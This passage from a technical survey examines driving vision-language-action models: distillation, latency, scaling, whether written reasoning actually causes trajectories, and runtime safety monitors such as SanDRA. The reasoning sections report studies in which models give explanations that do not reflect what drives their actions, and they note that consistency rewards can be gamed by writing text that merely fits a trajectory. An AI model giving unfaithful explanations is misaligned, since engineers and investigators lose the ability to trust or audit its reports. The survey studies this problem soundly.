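NVIDIA combines these methods in its driving models. Its *LLM Info* describes the larger Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, from which developers can distil compact students for DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's vehicle computer. In November 2026, NVIDIA released one such student, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which uses the reasoning part of a general model called Cosmos 3 Edge. NVIDIA rounds the size of this part to 2 billion parameters, while Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos3 Edge* gives 2.4 billion. An additional action expert, with about 0.2 billion parameters, produces the trajectory.

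According to 雷峰网, Alpamayo 2 Super wrote the explanations that the small model learned from. The labelling software finds the moments in recorded drives when the car's behaviour changed, such as when it began to slow down, and the large model explains the change. This avoids thousands of near-identical explanations for uneventful driving, but it would also tend to miss hazards that the recorded driver did not react to. The public dataset has about 3.7 million explanations and 115,000 hours of video.

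Each time it runs, the model processes 22 images from six cameras. It writes out an explanation in complex situations and outputs a single special token instead in routine ones. The action expert computes a trajectory in both cases. 雷峰网 notes that the published design has no separate component for judging risk, so the model itself has to learn which situations need an explanation. If it mistakes a dangerous scene for a routine one, it skips the explanation when reasoning would be most useful.

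The action expert outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and software adds these up into a path. The path cannot contain the sudden jumps in position that a wrong digit causes when coordinates are written as text. The action expert's errors do not change the backbone during training, so training the action expert cannot fix mistakes in how the backbone represents a scene.

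NVIDIA reports a delay of 160 to 190 ms from camera image to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.8 to 5.7 m. Achieving this required 8-bit weights, optimised software and speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The delay is well above the 50 ms that some researchers require, but a controller can follow the last 6.4-second trajectory while the model computes the next. The delay matters most when something unexpected happens and the last trajectory is no longer safe.

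Measuring how much driving ability Edge lost by being small would require comparing it with Alpamayo 2 Super on the same scenes. NVIDIA's gain from closed-loop training in AlpaGym does not measure that loss. The models' published open-loop errors are 0.52 m over 5 seconds for Edge and 0.911 m over 6.4 seconds for Super, but they come from different sets of scenes, so the lower figure does not mean that Edge is better.

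### A slow model beside a fast one

A car can also keep a large model if a faster component handles the moment-to-moment driving. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt LMDrive this way in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, keeping its 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and adding an action expert with 337 million parameters.

The two parts share the language model's key-value cache. Each layer of a language model stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model uses to look up earlier information when it processes later tokens. In Li and colleagues' system, the language model adds one frame to this cache every 200 ms. The action expert runs every 50 ms, combines the cache with the newest camera frame and outputs five waypoints. Because the cache can be up to 150 ms old, the developers trained the action expert with caches of random age. It learned to use the cache for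 context and the newest frame for what had just changed.

LMDrive's original program needs 89 ms per decision with a history of 40 frames, so it runs at every second 50 ms step and repeats its last command in between. To separate the effect of the new action expert from that of faster control, Li and colleagues also ran the expert at the old rate. All three versions drove 32 short routes in CARLA:

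| System | Fresh commands per second | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LMDrive | 10 | 28.8 | 37.0% |
| With action expert | 10 | 34.0 | 82.1% |
| With action expert | 20 | 32.9 | 94.0% |

The action expert accounts for the higher driving score. Doubling the rate of fresh commands helped the car finish its routes and reduced red-light violations by a third, but did not improve the score. The first and last rows each come from only two runs and the middle row from one, and scores varied by up to 1.6 points between runs.

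The faster system was no safer overall than the original, evidently because its policy had not learned how to deal with traffic. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per kilometre, but collisions with vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2, so the total stayed at about 13.5. On routes of several kilometres in another town, the new system completed 85% of the distance and the original only 13%. Yet the original had the higher driving score, 6.0 against 3.0, mostly because it stood still and avoided penalties.

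### Simulators that wait for the model

Many driving simulators pause simulated time while the policy computes. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the software sends the sensor data for one step, waits for a command, applies it and then moves the traffic forward. A policy that takes 5 seconds per step gets the same score as one that takes 5 milliseconds if both give the same commands. This makes experiments repeatable and lets researchers test large models on modest hardware, but the score doesn't account for what would have happened on the road during the delay.

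Even Li and colleagues' system benefits from the CARLA simulator waiting for it. The models need about 32 ms per step, but the whole program, including the formatting of sensor data, takes 58 ms, which is 8 ms longer than the 50 ms step. The car therefore gets 20 new commands per second of simulated time but only about 17 per second of real time. In a vehicle, the program would fall behind and have to skip steps. Li and colleagues report this and say that they did not optimise the extra software.

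DiLu took several seconds per decision, so it depended far more on the simulator pausing while it decided. A researcher can remove this advantage by measuring the response time on the intended vehicle computer and delaying each command by that much in simulated time. If the model takes 2 seconds to answer, the simulator keeps the traffic moving for 2 seconds while the vehicle follows the old command, then applies the new one. Response times vary, so a fair test would draw the delay from the measured times, including the slowest.

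Pausing the simulator also distorts comparisons between model sizes. A larger model usually takes longer to respond, but in a paused simulator it gets the benefit of its size without the delay affecting its driving.

### What small models reveal about larger ones

Researchers often hope that a result from a small model will also hold for a larger one. The best evidence for regular improvement with scale in driving comes from Waymo, though from models without a language model. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks receive lists of road users, traffic lights and map lines and predict how the ego vehicle and others will move. Their training loss approximately follows

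L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. E is the loss remaining with unlimited model size and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, increasing model size alone has limited benefit because it reduces only the middle term.

The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.63, and the best number of examples as compute to the power of 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which trained a similar motion model from scratch, also found that larger models were more accurate when there was enough data.

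Baniodeh and colleagues then tested whether the trend held in closed loop. They briefly trained the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios. Failures fell smoothly as pretraining compute increased. A run counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or got well ahead of or behind the human driver, so the measure reflects similarity to human driving as well as safety.

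Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop results did not carry over to closed loop. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared planners that differed in architecture, size and training objective, while their own models differed only in scale. The regular trend therefore supports predictions among models that share a design and training method, but gives little basis for predicting how a different architecture will perform.

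The result is also hard to apply to language models. The largest network in the study has less than a quarter of the parameters of the smallest language models discussed here. At equal computing power, the best motion model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. A small model could also match a larger one by generating more candidate trajectories, but past a certain point the larger model made better use of the same computing power. Comparing models with equal parameter counts is therefore not always the fairest approach.

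Results for language models vary much less regularly with size. *Safety4DM* (2026) tested three model families on queries to a digital map of traffic risks, a task related to driving but not involving it. Gemma 3 answered 25% of the queries correctly with 1 billion parameters, 82% with 4 billion and 94% with 27 billion. DeepSeek-R1 answered 47% correctly with 7 billion and 97% with 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model therefore did far better than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, although the two families were nearly equal at around 30 billion.

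These figures also show that extrapolation can fail within a model family. Gemma's error rate fell from 75.3% to 18.2% between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Had it kept falling at that rate on a logarithmic scale, it would have been 2.6% at 27 billion, but it was 6.1%. But someone who had only the 1-billion-parameter result might have concluded that Gemma could not do the task at all.

*SSP* (2026) compared model sizes on a task closer to driving. Four Qwen3-VL models received six videos, which showed a car cutting in or a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road, each as a generated video, a CARLA simulation and a test-track recording. For nine moments from each video, 54 in total, the models had to plan a physically possible trajectory with the right response. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 3 cases (5.6%) and the 32-billion one in 23 (42.6%). A model with 30 billion parameters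 that uses only about 3 billion for each token succeeded in 34 (63.0%), but one with 235 billion succeeded in only 23 (42.6%). Moments from the same video are similar, so the order of the best three could easily change with other videos.

Other comparisons change more than model size. In *AD-H*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report that a planner with 3 billion parameters and a controller with 350 million drove better in CARLA than systems with 7 billion. The planner writes short commands such as "slow down to ensure safety", and the controller turns them into waypoints. They trained both parts on 1.15 million frames labelled with such commands. Their result suggests that dividing the task well and using better labels can matter more than size, but it does not show how their system would perform with a larger planner.

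Small-model experiments can reasonably guide design choices. A researcher can compare ten input formats or reward functions on a small model, repeat each comparison and try only the best on a large one. An effect will probably persist at a somewhat larger size if it is big, has a known cause and appears at several sizes in one model family. For example, a larger model still can't react to a vehicle that is missing from its input.

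The argument against generalizing from small models is that the same change can help one model and hurt another. In the ETH tests, fine-tuning on GPT-4o's examples raised accuracy by 3.9 points for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and 7.8 points for Phi-4 (14 billion), but lowered it by 7.6 points for Gemma 2 (9 billion). A researcher who had tested only the two smallest models would have predicted an improvement for all four.

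Safety claims are especially hard to transfer from one model size to another. A larger model might recognise an unusual hazard that a small one misses, but it might also respond too late or fail in situations where the small one does well. Average accuracy is a poor guide to either possibility. A small model's success or failure is therefore best treated as evidence about that model on that task until tests at other sizes support a broader claim.

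### What a small-model paper should report

Small models make it affordable to answer several questions that papers often leave open. A useful paper would report:

- Results from several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the examples. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. With five runs of each version, this falls to 1.3. Anvar and colleagues' unstable results with Qwen's rewards show how misleading single runs can be.
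- A baseline without a language model that has the same information and training data. In *SARAD*, decision trees achieved most of the improvement. For the ETH compliance test, the natural baseline is the program that supplied the correct answers.
- The full response time on the intended computer, from sensor data to command, with the slowest 1% of cases as well as the median. The paper should also say whether the simulator waited, and give the score with the delay included.
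- The size of every language model in the system, including those that run only during training. Qwen3-0.6B is the small model in *SARAD*, but the much larger Qwen-Plus suggested the actions.
- Results for at least three sizes from the same family, with the same data and prompts, if the paper draws conclusions about larger models.

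## Whether instructions and written reasoning control the driving

A driving VLA can receive an instruction and write an explanation, yet choose its trajectory almost independently of both. Researchers have separately tested whether the car follows instructions, whether the explanation causes the action, and whether writing text improves the driving. The answers can differ. Writing could improve a model's driving because the extra tokens give it more computation, even if the words are irrelevant. A model could also follow the instruction "turn left" and give a false reason for turning.

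### Opposite instructions in the same scene

A policy that turns left when instructed to may be following the instruction, or it may turn left at that junction whatever the instruction. *Language2Drive* distinguishes these cases by running each scene twice with opposite instructions, both safe and feasible. The two runs start with the same map, traffic, sensor history and random seed. Software then checks whether the car carried out the whole instruction. For "Park in space B204", the car must stop inside that space, at a valid angle, for a required time.

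Let *s*₀ be 1 if the car carries out the first instruction and 0 if not, and let *s*₁ be the same for the second. The benchmark averages two scores over all pairs:

individual success = 100 × mean of (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2

paired success = 100 × mean of *s*₀*s*₁

If the instructions are "turn left" and "go straight", a policy that always turns left scores 50 on individual success but 0 on paired success. A policy that obeys both instructions scores 100 on each measure.

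The CARLA part has 64 pairs, each with two alternatives in three wordings, so every model drives 384 runs. Another 30 pairs, with one wording each, use reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim. Drivers with privileged information completed both alternatives of every pair under three random seeds, so every task is possible. In the results selected here, "safety" is the share of runs in which the car neither collided nor left the road.

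| Model | CARLA: individual, paired | Reconstructed scenes: individual, paired | Reconstructed scenes: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1%, 1.0% | 11.7%, 0% | 100% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | – | 13.3%, 0% | 93.3% |
| SimLingo | 7.8%, 1.0% | 6.7%, 3.3% | 68.3% |
| LMDrive | 12.2%, 0% | – | – |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, 4 billion | 1.8%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 43.3% |

Across the six main CARLA models, 93.2% of successful runs were not matched by a success in the paired run, which gave a different instruction. Alpamayo 1.5 drove the reconstructed scenes with perfect safety but never succeeded in both runs of a pair. In one pair, it was told to keep its lane in one run and to change to the left lane in the other. It kept its lane both times, and both runs earned a full driving score, which measures progress along a reference path.

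The 93.2% figure does not distinguish a policy that ignores instructions from one that tries to follow them and fails, because only about 5% of the CARLA runs succeeded. If every run had an independent 5% chance of success, 95% of the successes would also lack a counterpart. Under looser criteria, Alpamayo 1.5 satisfied both instructions in 31% of the CARLA pairs, which suggests that poor execution is part of the problem, provided those criteria exclude the opposite behaviour.

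An open-loop test gives more direct evidence that the models neglect instructions. For 441 pairs based on Waymo recordings, the reference trajectories for the two instructions were 3.96 m apart on average, but the trajectories that four models planned were only 0.18 to 0.36 m apart.

Success also depended on wording. SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 CARLA instructions in at least one wording, but failed 9 of those 15 in another wording with the same meaning. There were no successes in the 504 runs that required visiting places in order, following a conditional instruction or returning to a remembered place. The benchmark also includes six requests that a car should not follow literally. The six main models properly refused three times in total, but none carried out a safe alternative in the 24 trials that called for one.

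The models used their released weights and had no training on these tasks, so better training might improve the results. Still, the results show that a high safety score is not evidence that a model follows instructions.

### Editing the reasoning

A trajectory can be independent of the written reasoning because the model has other information to plan from, such as the car's speed and past positions. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters on about 50,000 nuPlan samples, using LoRA. GPT-4.1 had written an explanation of the human driver's trajectory for each sample. The versions differed in what they received and whether they wrote reasoning:

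| Version | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route; writes reasoning | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route; no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only; no reasoning | 92.5 |
| Images only; writes reasoning | 79.2 |

The planner without images did as well as the full model. When the researchers replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the model still scored 92.2. They also mirrored the car's recent path in the input, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed sides too, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

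These results show a problem with the test as well as the models. If a planner with no view of the traffic can score 92.5, few of the scenes can have required it to react to anything unexpected. The traffic did not react to the car, and the score covers plans of only 3 seconds. Reasoning might matter more in harder scenes. Song and colleagues also tried GRPO with rewards for accurate locations and speeds, but this did not improve the full model's planning.

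Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four released models. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If D is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

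They also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the effect of two edits as a percentage of that movement. The ORION results come from nuScenes scenes and the others from NVIDIA recordings.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% |

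For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. For Alpamayo 1.5, however, deleting the text had almost no effect, but changing the decision moved the trajectory.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between written reasoning and driving as weak even in Alpamayo 1.5. That judgment partly depends on comparing it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a drastic intervention. Changing the written decision moved the end of the model's trajectory an average of 2.1 m more than paraphrasing it did, which is more than half a lane width. This would be a large response to swapping "nudge left" for "nudge right", but a very small one to swapping "stop" for "keep driving".

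Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, made similar edits while the models drove in CARLA. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less than it did with the model's own reasoning. On another route, the model kept getting stuck and failed all four attempts, and its explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers supplied text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

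Replacing ORION's text also changed its planned driving, but the meaning of the new text made little difference. One braking explanation shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in 3 seconds by 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. Yet stated intentions matched speed changes more closely overall in ORION than in the Alpamayo models. Agreement between text and action is therefore poor evidence that the text causes the action.

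Both studies found that the content of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5 but hardly affects ORION. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the effects they measured for Alpamayo are probably upper bounds. CARLA's simulated images differ from the real recordings Alpamayo was trained on, so the model may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road.

### Changing the images

An explanation should also depend on what the cameras show. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of this, DriveBench, which has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions and covers clean images, corrupted images and questions with no image. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), the main finding was that models often gave plausible answers without usable visual information. In one set of questions about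 the car's behaviour, about 78.6% of the correct answers were "Going Straight", so a model could score well without any image. DriveBench tests only answers, while later studies also measured trajectories.

Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that a model's explanation gave as the reason for its driving, such as a stopped truck. They erased between 104 and 164 objects per model and reran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on the edited images. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text depended on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its planned path stayed nearly the same.

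They also compared stated and planned directions in unedited scenes. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on nuScenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This comparison may understate Alpamayo's consistency, because its explanations often describe small nudges within a lane. A car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that raw coordinates can make an ordinary bend look like a lane change, so they measured trajectories relative to the lanes on the map.

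In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA added noise or fog to Alpamayo-R1's camera images, or changed their brightness, in 1,996 scenes. The trajectory moved by roughly 0.5 m per point when the model's written explanation stayed the same and 2.7 m when it changed (4.1 m and 21.8 m when all 64 points are combined). A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning that the trajectory has shifted, but it may not be the cause, since heavy noise can disrupt the text and the trajectory separately. In dark images, 39% of the explanations changed, while the average error relative to the human driver rose by only 0.05 m.

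*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which objects matter. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car now, a pedestrian at the kerb could affect it by stepping out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models fine-tuned for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points below general-purpose models with the same language backbone. The models' accuracy on the questions did not correlate with the accuracy of their trajectories, but with so few models only a strong correlation would have been detectable.

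### When writing text improves driving

Written reasoning can improve driving even if it is a poor explanation. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, with and without written reasoning. The reasoning raised the success rate on 14.5% of the routes, lowered it on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest.

They then trained a small network, called a gate, to determine at each frame whether SimLingo should write, while keeping SimLingo frozen. The gate has 0.11 million parameters and uses the model's internal representation just before the text would begin. To create training labels, they ran SimLingo on about 400 other routes in both modes and marked those where writing raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. On some of these routes, they marked only the stretches where the driving differed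 most between the two modes.

| When SimLingo writes | Frames with text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | nearly 100% | 66.9% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 20% | 70.0% |
| According to a speed threshold | 30% | 71.8% |
| When the gate decides | 21% | 76.2% |

The gate also raised the driving score on Longest6 v2, a test with long routes, from 22 to 36. It cut the average computing time per frame from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds, still 11 times the 50-millisecond target.

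Writing out reasoning all the time was no better than never writing it, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments. Those moments depend more on the model than on the scene. A gate trained for another model, CriticVLA, raised SimLingo's success rate only to 71.6%, and a rule that switched on writing for complex routes did no better. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs to reason in difficult traffic and can skip it elsewhere. The two modes may make different mistakes, in which case a gate choosing between two imperfect policies that write no text might also beat both.

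The gain was no larger in unusual scenes, where general knowledge from language should help most. On Fail2Drive, the gate raised SimLingo's success rate from 79.3% to 84.0% in standard scenes and from 55.0% to 59.0% in unusual ones, such as animals on the road and full blockages. BevAD, a planner that uses six cameras and no language labels, reached 68.7% in the unusual scenes.

Ling and colleagues also tried a gate on NAVSIM with the model ReCogDrive, which scored 84.1 with text, 86.0 without text and 87.0 with the gate. In ReCogDrive, however, the text is the trajectory, and a separate network does the planning when the text is skipped. The scores are therefore a comparison of two ways of producing a trajectory and provide little evidence about reasoning.

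Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a more consistent benefit for Alpamayo-R1, whose open-loop error was 11.8% lower on average with written reasoning. They suppressed the reasoning by limiting the model to one token of text. They acknowledge that this also changes the amount of text. The limit may also put the model at a disadvantage, because the model learned to plan after writing an explanation.

Text can most clearly influence the driving when it stores information that the images no longer contain. At an all-way stop, a driver needs to know which car arrived first, but a VLA may receive less than a second of video. Yan and colleagues report better driving at such junctions with their model, which receives its own earlier notes.

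### Training the explanation to match the action

Developers can reward a model when its explanation and trajectory agree. *Alpamayo-R1* describes such a reward, along with feedback from a large reasoning model on the quality of the text. Such training may strengthen the explanation's causal effect on the trajectory. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-loop tests, replacing the text had an effect 3 to 5 times larger on Alpamayo 1.5 than on the released version of Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised fine-tuning, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

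Rewarding a model only for its trajectory does not reliably improve its written reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had an annotator compare Alpamayo's explanations for 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectory often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the result, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached it.

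A critic called Pinocchio checks five links for consistency: images to scene description, description to justification, justification to meta-action, justification to trajectory, and meta-action to trajectory. An explanation counts as consistent only if all five links are. Using the critic as a reward improved the study's measure of faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training for trajectory accuracy. On artificial images of rare situations, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to the changed scene as an existing model did.

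Foutter and colleagues state that this kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. A model can earn the reward by using the text to guide the trajectory, or by determining a trajectory internally and learning to write text that fits it.

The same limit applies to AlpaJudge, the model NVIDIA used to score Alpamayo 2 Edge's reasoning. NVIDIA offers reference-based and reference-free variants for evaluating explanations, selecting training examples and supplying rewards. A similar reference-free judge in *VeriFine* (2026) gives the action and the explanation the same relative weights as AlpaJudge does. Scores from its large teacher model, Claude Opus 5, correlated with human ratings at 0.85, and scores from a compact version at 0.76. Human raters can judge whether an explanation is accurate and sensible, but neither they nor a judge calibrated to their ratings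 can tell from reading it whether it influenced the car.

### What a reasoning trace can show an investigator

NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo's human-readable explanations as a distinguishing feature. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that written reasons let engineers question and audit a model in ways that a black-box planner does not allow. But these explanations can mislead engineers if the trajectory depends mainly on the car's past motion, as in Song and colleagues' models. Suppose such a car hits a pedestrian, and the log contains the explanation "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear". Engineers would naturally conclude that the model failed to detect the pedestrian, yet the car might have taken the same path with "pedestrian ahead" in the log. Improving pedestrian detection could then correct the explanation without correcting the driving.

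The written reasoning, or trace, is still useful evidence. If it correctly describes a pedestrian in an unusual place, the model probably had that information, so an investigator can look for the fault in planning. An omission is weaker evidence, because a one-sentence explanation leaves out most of the scene. Across many drives, traces can reveal recurring errors, such as mentions of speed bumps that do not exist. If the trace and the trajectory conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

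Yu and colleagues checked 150 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described the scene incorrectly. Traces about following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about lane changes in only 16 of 42. Among the 100 reliable traces, the trajectory contradicted or failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. They do suggest that a mismatch is worth investigating, although a trajectory can match its trace and still be unsafe.

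An investigator can learn more by rerunning the model on the moment before the crash with one thing changed. This requires the developer to have saved the images, the car's motion data, the instruction, the trace, the random seed and the exact model weights. If the car brakes when the investigator replaces the trace with "Stop for the pedestrian", the text could control the action in that scene. If erasing the pedestrian from the images leaves the trajectory unchanged, the policy was not reacting to the pedestrian, whatever the trace contains. The result applies only to that model and scene, since the editing studies found large differences between models.

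Some models, such as SimLingo with the gate and Alpamayo 2 Edge, write out their reasoning only when necessary. If one of them crashes in a scene where it wrote nothing, investigators will have no written explanation to examine.

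## Safety checks around the language model

A language model can score well on average and give sensible written explanations but still propose a dangerous action, so many developers add a separate monitor that can reject or replace its proposals. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when safety is at risk.

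Companies also limit or check the models in their driving systems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints, because it is too slow for real-time control. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with its end-to-end driving model. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Mobileye's slow reasoning model can make the planner more cautious but cannot steer or brake.

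### SanDRA: checking a ranked list

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, describe one of the most complete published designs. Their system, SanDRA, makes each decision as follows:

1. Software describes the scene in words, and the language model returns a ranked list of action pairs, usually three. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (follow the lane, change left or change right).
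2. Software turns each pair into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. G means "always" and F means "eventually". "Accelerate" becomes G(*a* > 0.2 m/s²), and "change left" becomes FG(in the left lane), which means that the car eventually enters the left lane and stays there. Developers can add traffic rules to the formula.
3. Reachability analysis computes *R*ₖ(φ), the set of states the car could be in at time step *k* if it satisfied the formula φ and had hit nothing so far. If this set is empty at any step up to the planning horizon, the action has no safe continuation and the software discards it.
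4. The car carries out the highest-ranked pair that passes, or a conventional planner looks for a trajectory inside its reachable sets.
5. If no pair passes, or the language model answers too late or unusably, the car follows a fail-safe plan that the software has computed in parallel.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s, its acceleration can be anything from −6 to +6 m/s², and a stationary lorry is 35 m ahead. If the car accelerates, it travels at least 40.4 m in 2 seconds, so every possible position is inside or beyond the lorry. That leaves the reachable set empty, and the check rejects "accelerate". "Keep speed" fails for the same reason. "Decelerate" passes because full braking stops the car after 33.3 m.

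The fail-safe plan covers what happens after the horizon. If the lorry were only 32 m away and the horizon were 2.5 seconds, "decelerate" would pass the check, because a car under full braking covers 31.25 m in that time. But the car would still be moving at 5 m/s and would hit the lorry a moment later. SanDRA therefore also keeps a plan that ends in a state the car can safely remain in indefinitely, such as a standstill or following the vehicle ahead under a verified cruise controller. If the next decision produces no new safe plan, the car carries out the old one.

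In one recorded German scene, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the passenger command "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first, entering that lane at the same speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third. The check rejected the first two because of predicted collisions and accepted the third. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules, the check rejected the third as well. The car was already too close to the one ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbade. The fail-safe plan then stopped the car.

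### What SanDRA's tests found

On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed the check 99.8% of the time on average. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on recorded motorway driving, using LoRA for Qwen3. Each model's first suggestion then passed more than 99% of the time. This result is less impressive because over 98% of the drivers in both datasets stayed in their lane. A model can learn to suggest that almost every time, and the tests didn't compare the models with one that always gives the same answer.

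Checking took an average of 0.033 seconds, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for Qwen3 to respond. (The paper calls the second model Qwen3-0.8B in its runtime results, so its size is uncertain.) Checking all 12 possible action pairs without a language model was also faster than waiting for either model's answer. The system can therefore find a safe action without the language model, which helps choose among the safe ones, for example by favoring the one that best fits the passenger's request.

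The closed-loop tests used GPT-4o in highway-env, with DiLu for comparison. The table gives results for three traffic settings, with 30 runs in each. One version of the check assumes every other vehicle keeps its speed, and the other allows for every motion those vehicles could make within set physical limits.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps under the fail-safe plan | Distance in successful runs |
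|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | – | 117, 95, 102 m |
| SanDRA, constant speed | 83%, 73%, 83% | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% | 114, 94, 99 m |
| SanDRA, constant speed, traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% | 84, 68, 73 m |
| SanDRA, all motions | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% | 114, 89, 86 m |
| SanDRA, all motions, traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% | 86, 70, 72 m |

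Each run lasted 30 decisions at five per second, or 6 seconds of driving. GPT-4o took nearly that long to produce a single answer, so these results depend on the simulator pausing while the model responds.

### What the guarantee assumes

Lin and colleagues state that the safety guarantee depends on the prediction of other road users. With the constant-speed prediction, up to 27% of runs still ended in a collision, although the car carried out only checked actions or the fail-safe manoeuvre. This prediction is wrong when a vehicle ahead brakes, for example. Allowing for every motion within assumed limits removed these collisions, but a car driving the wrong way, or one that the sensors missed, is outside those limits.

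Computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger set that contains it. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe under the predictions, but a non-empty set does not prove that the action is safe, because it may contain only states that the real car cannot reach. A planner still has to find a trajectory inside the set, and if it cannot, the car needs the fail-safe plan.

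### Jev-AD: choosing among predicted outcomes

SanDRA applies its check after the language model has answered. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) predicts the consequences of every action first and includes them in the model's input.

Their system, Jev-AD, is built on Jev, a typed decision model that the company TypeSafe announced in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines such a model as one that takes a situation and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for every answer without writing any text. This resembles scoring a fixed list of actions, as in the earlier motorway merge example. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes an open version that uses a language model's scores for the answer letters and trains only a LoRA adapter.

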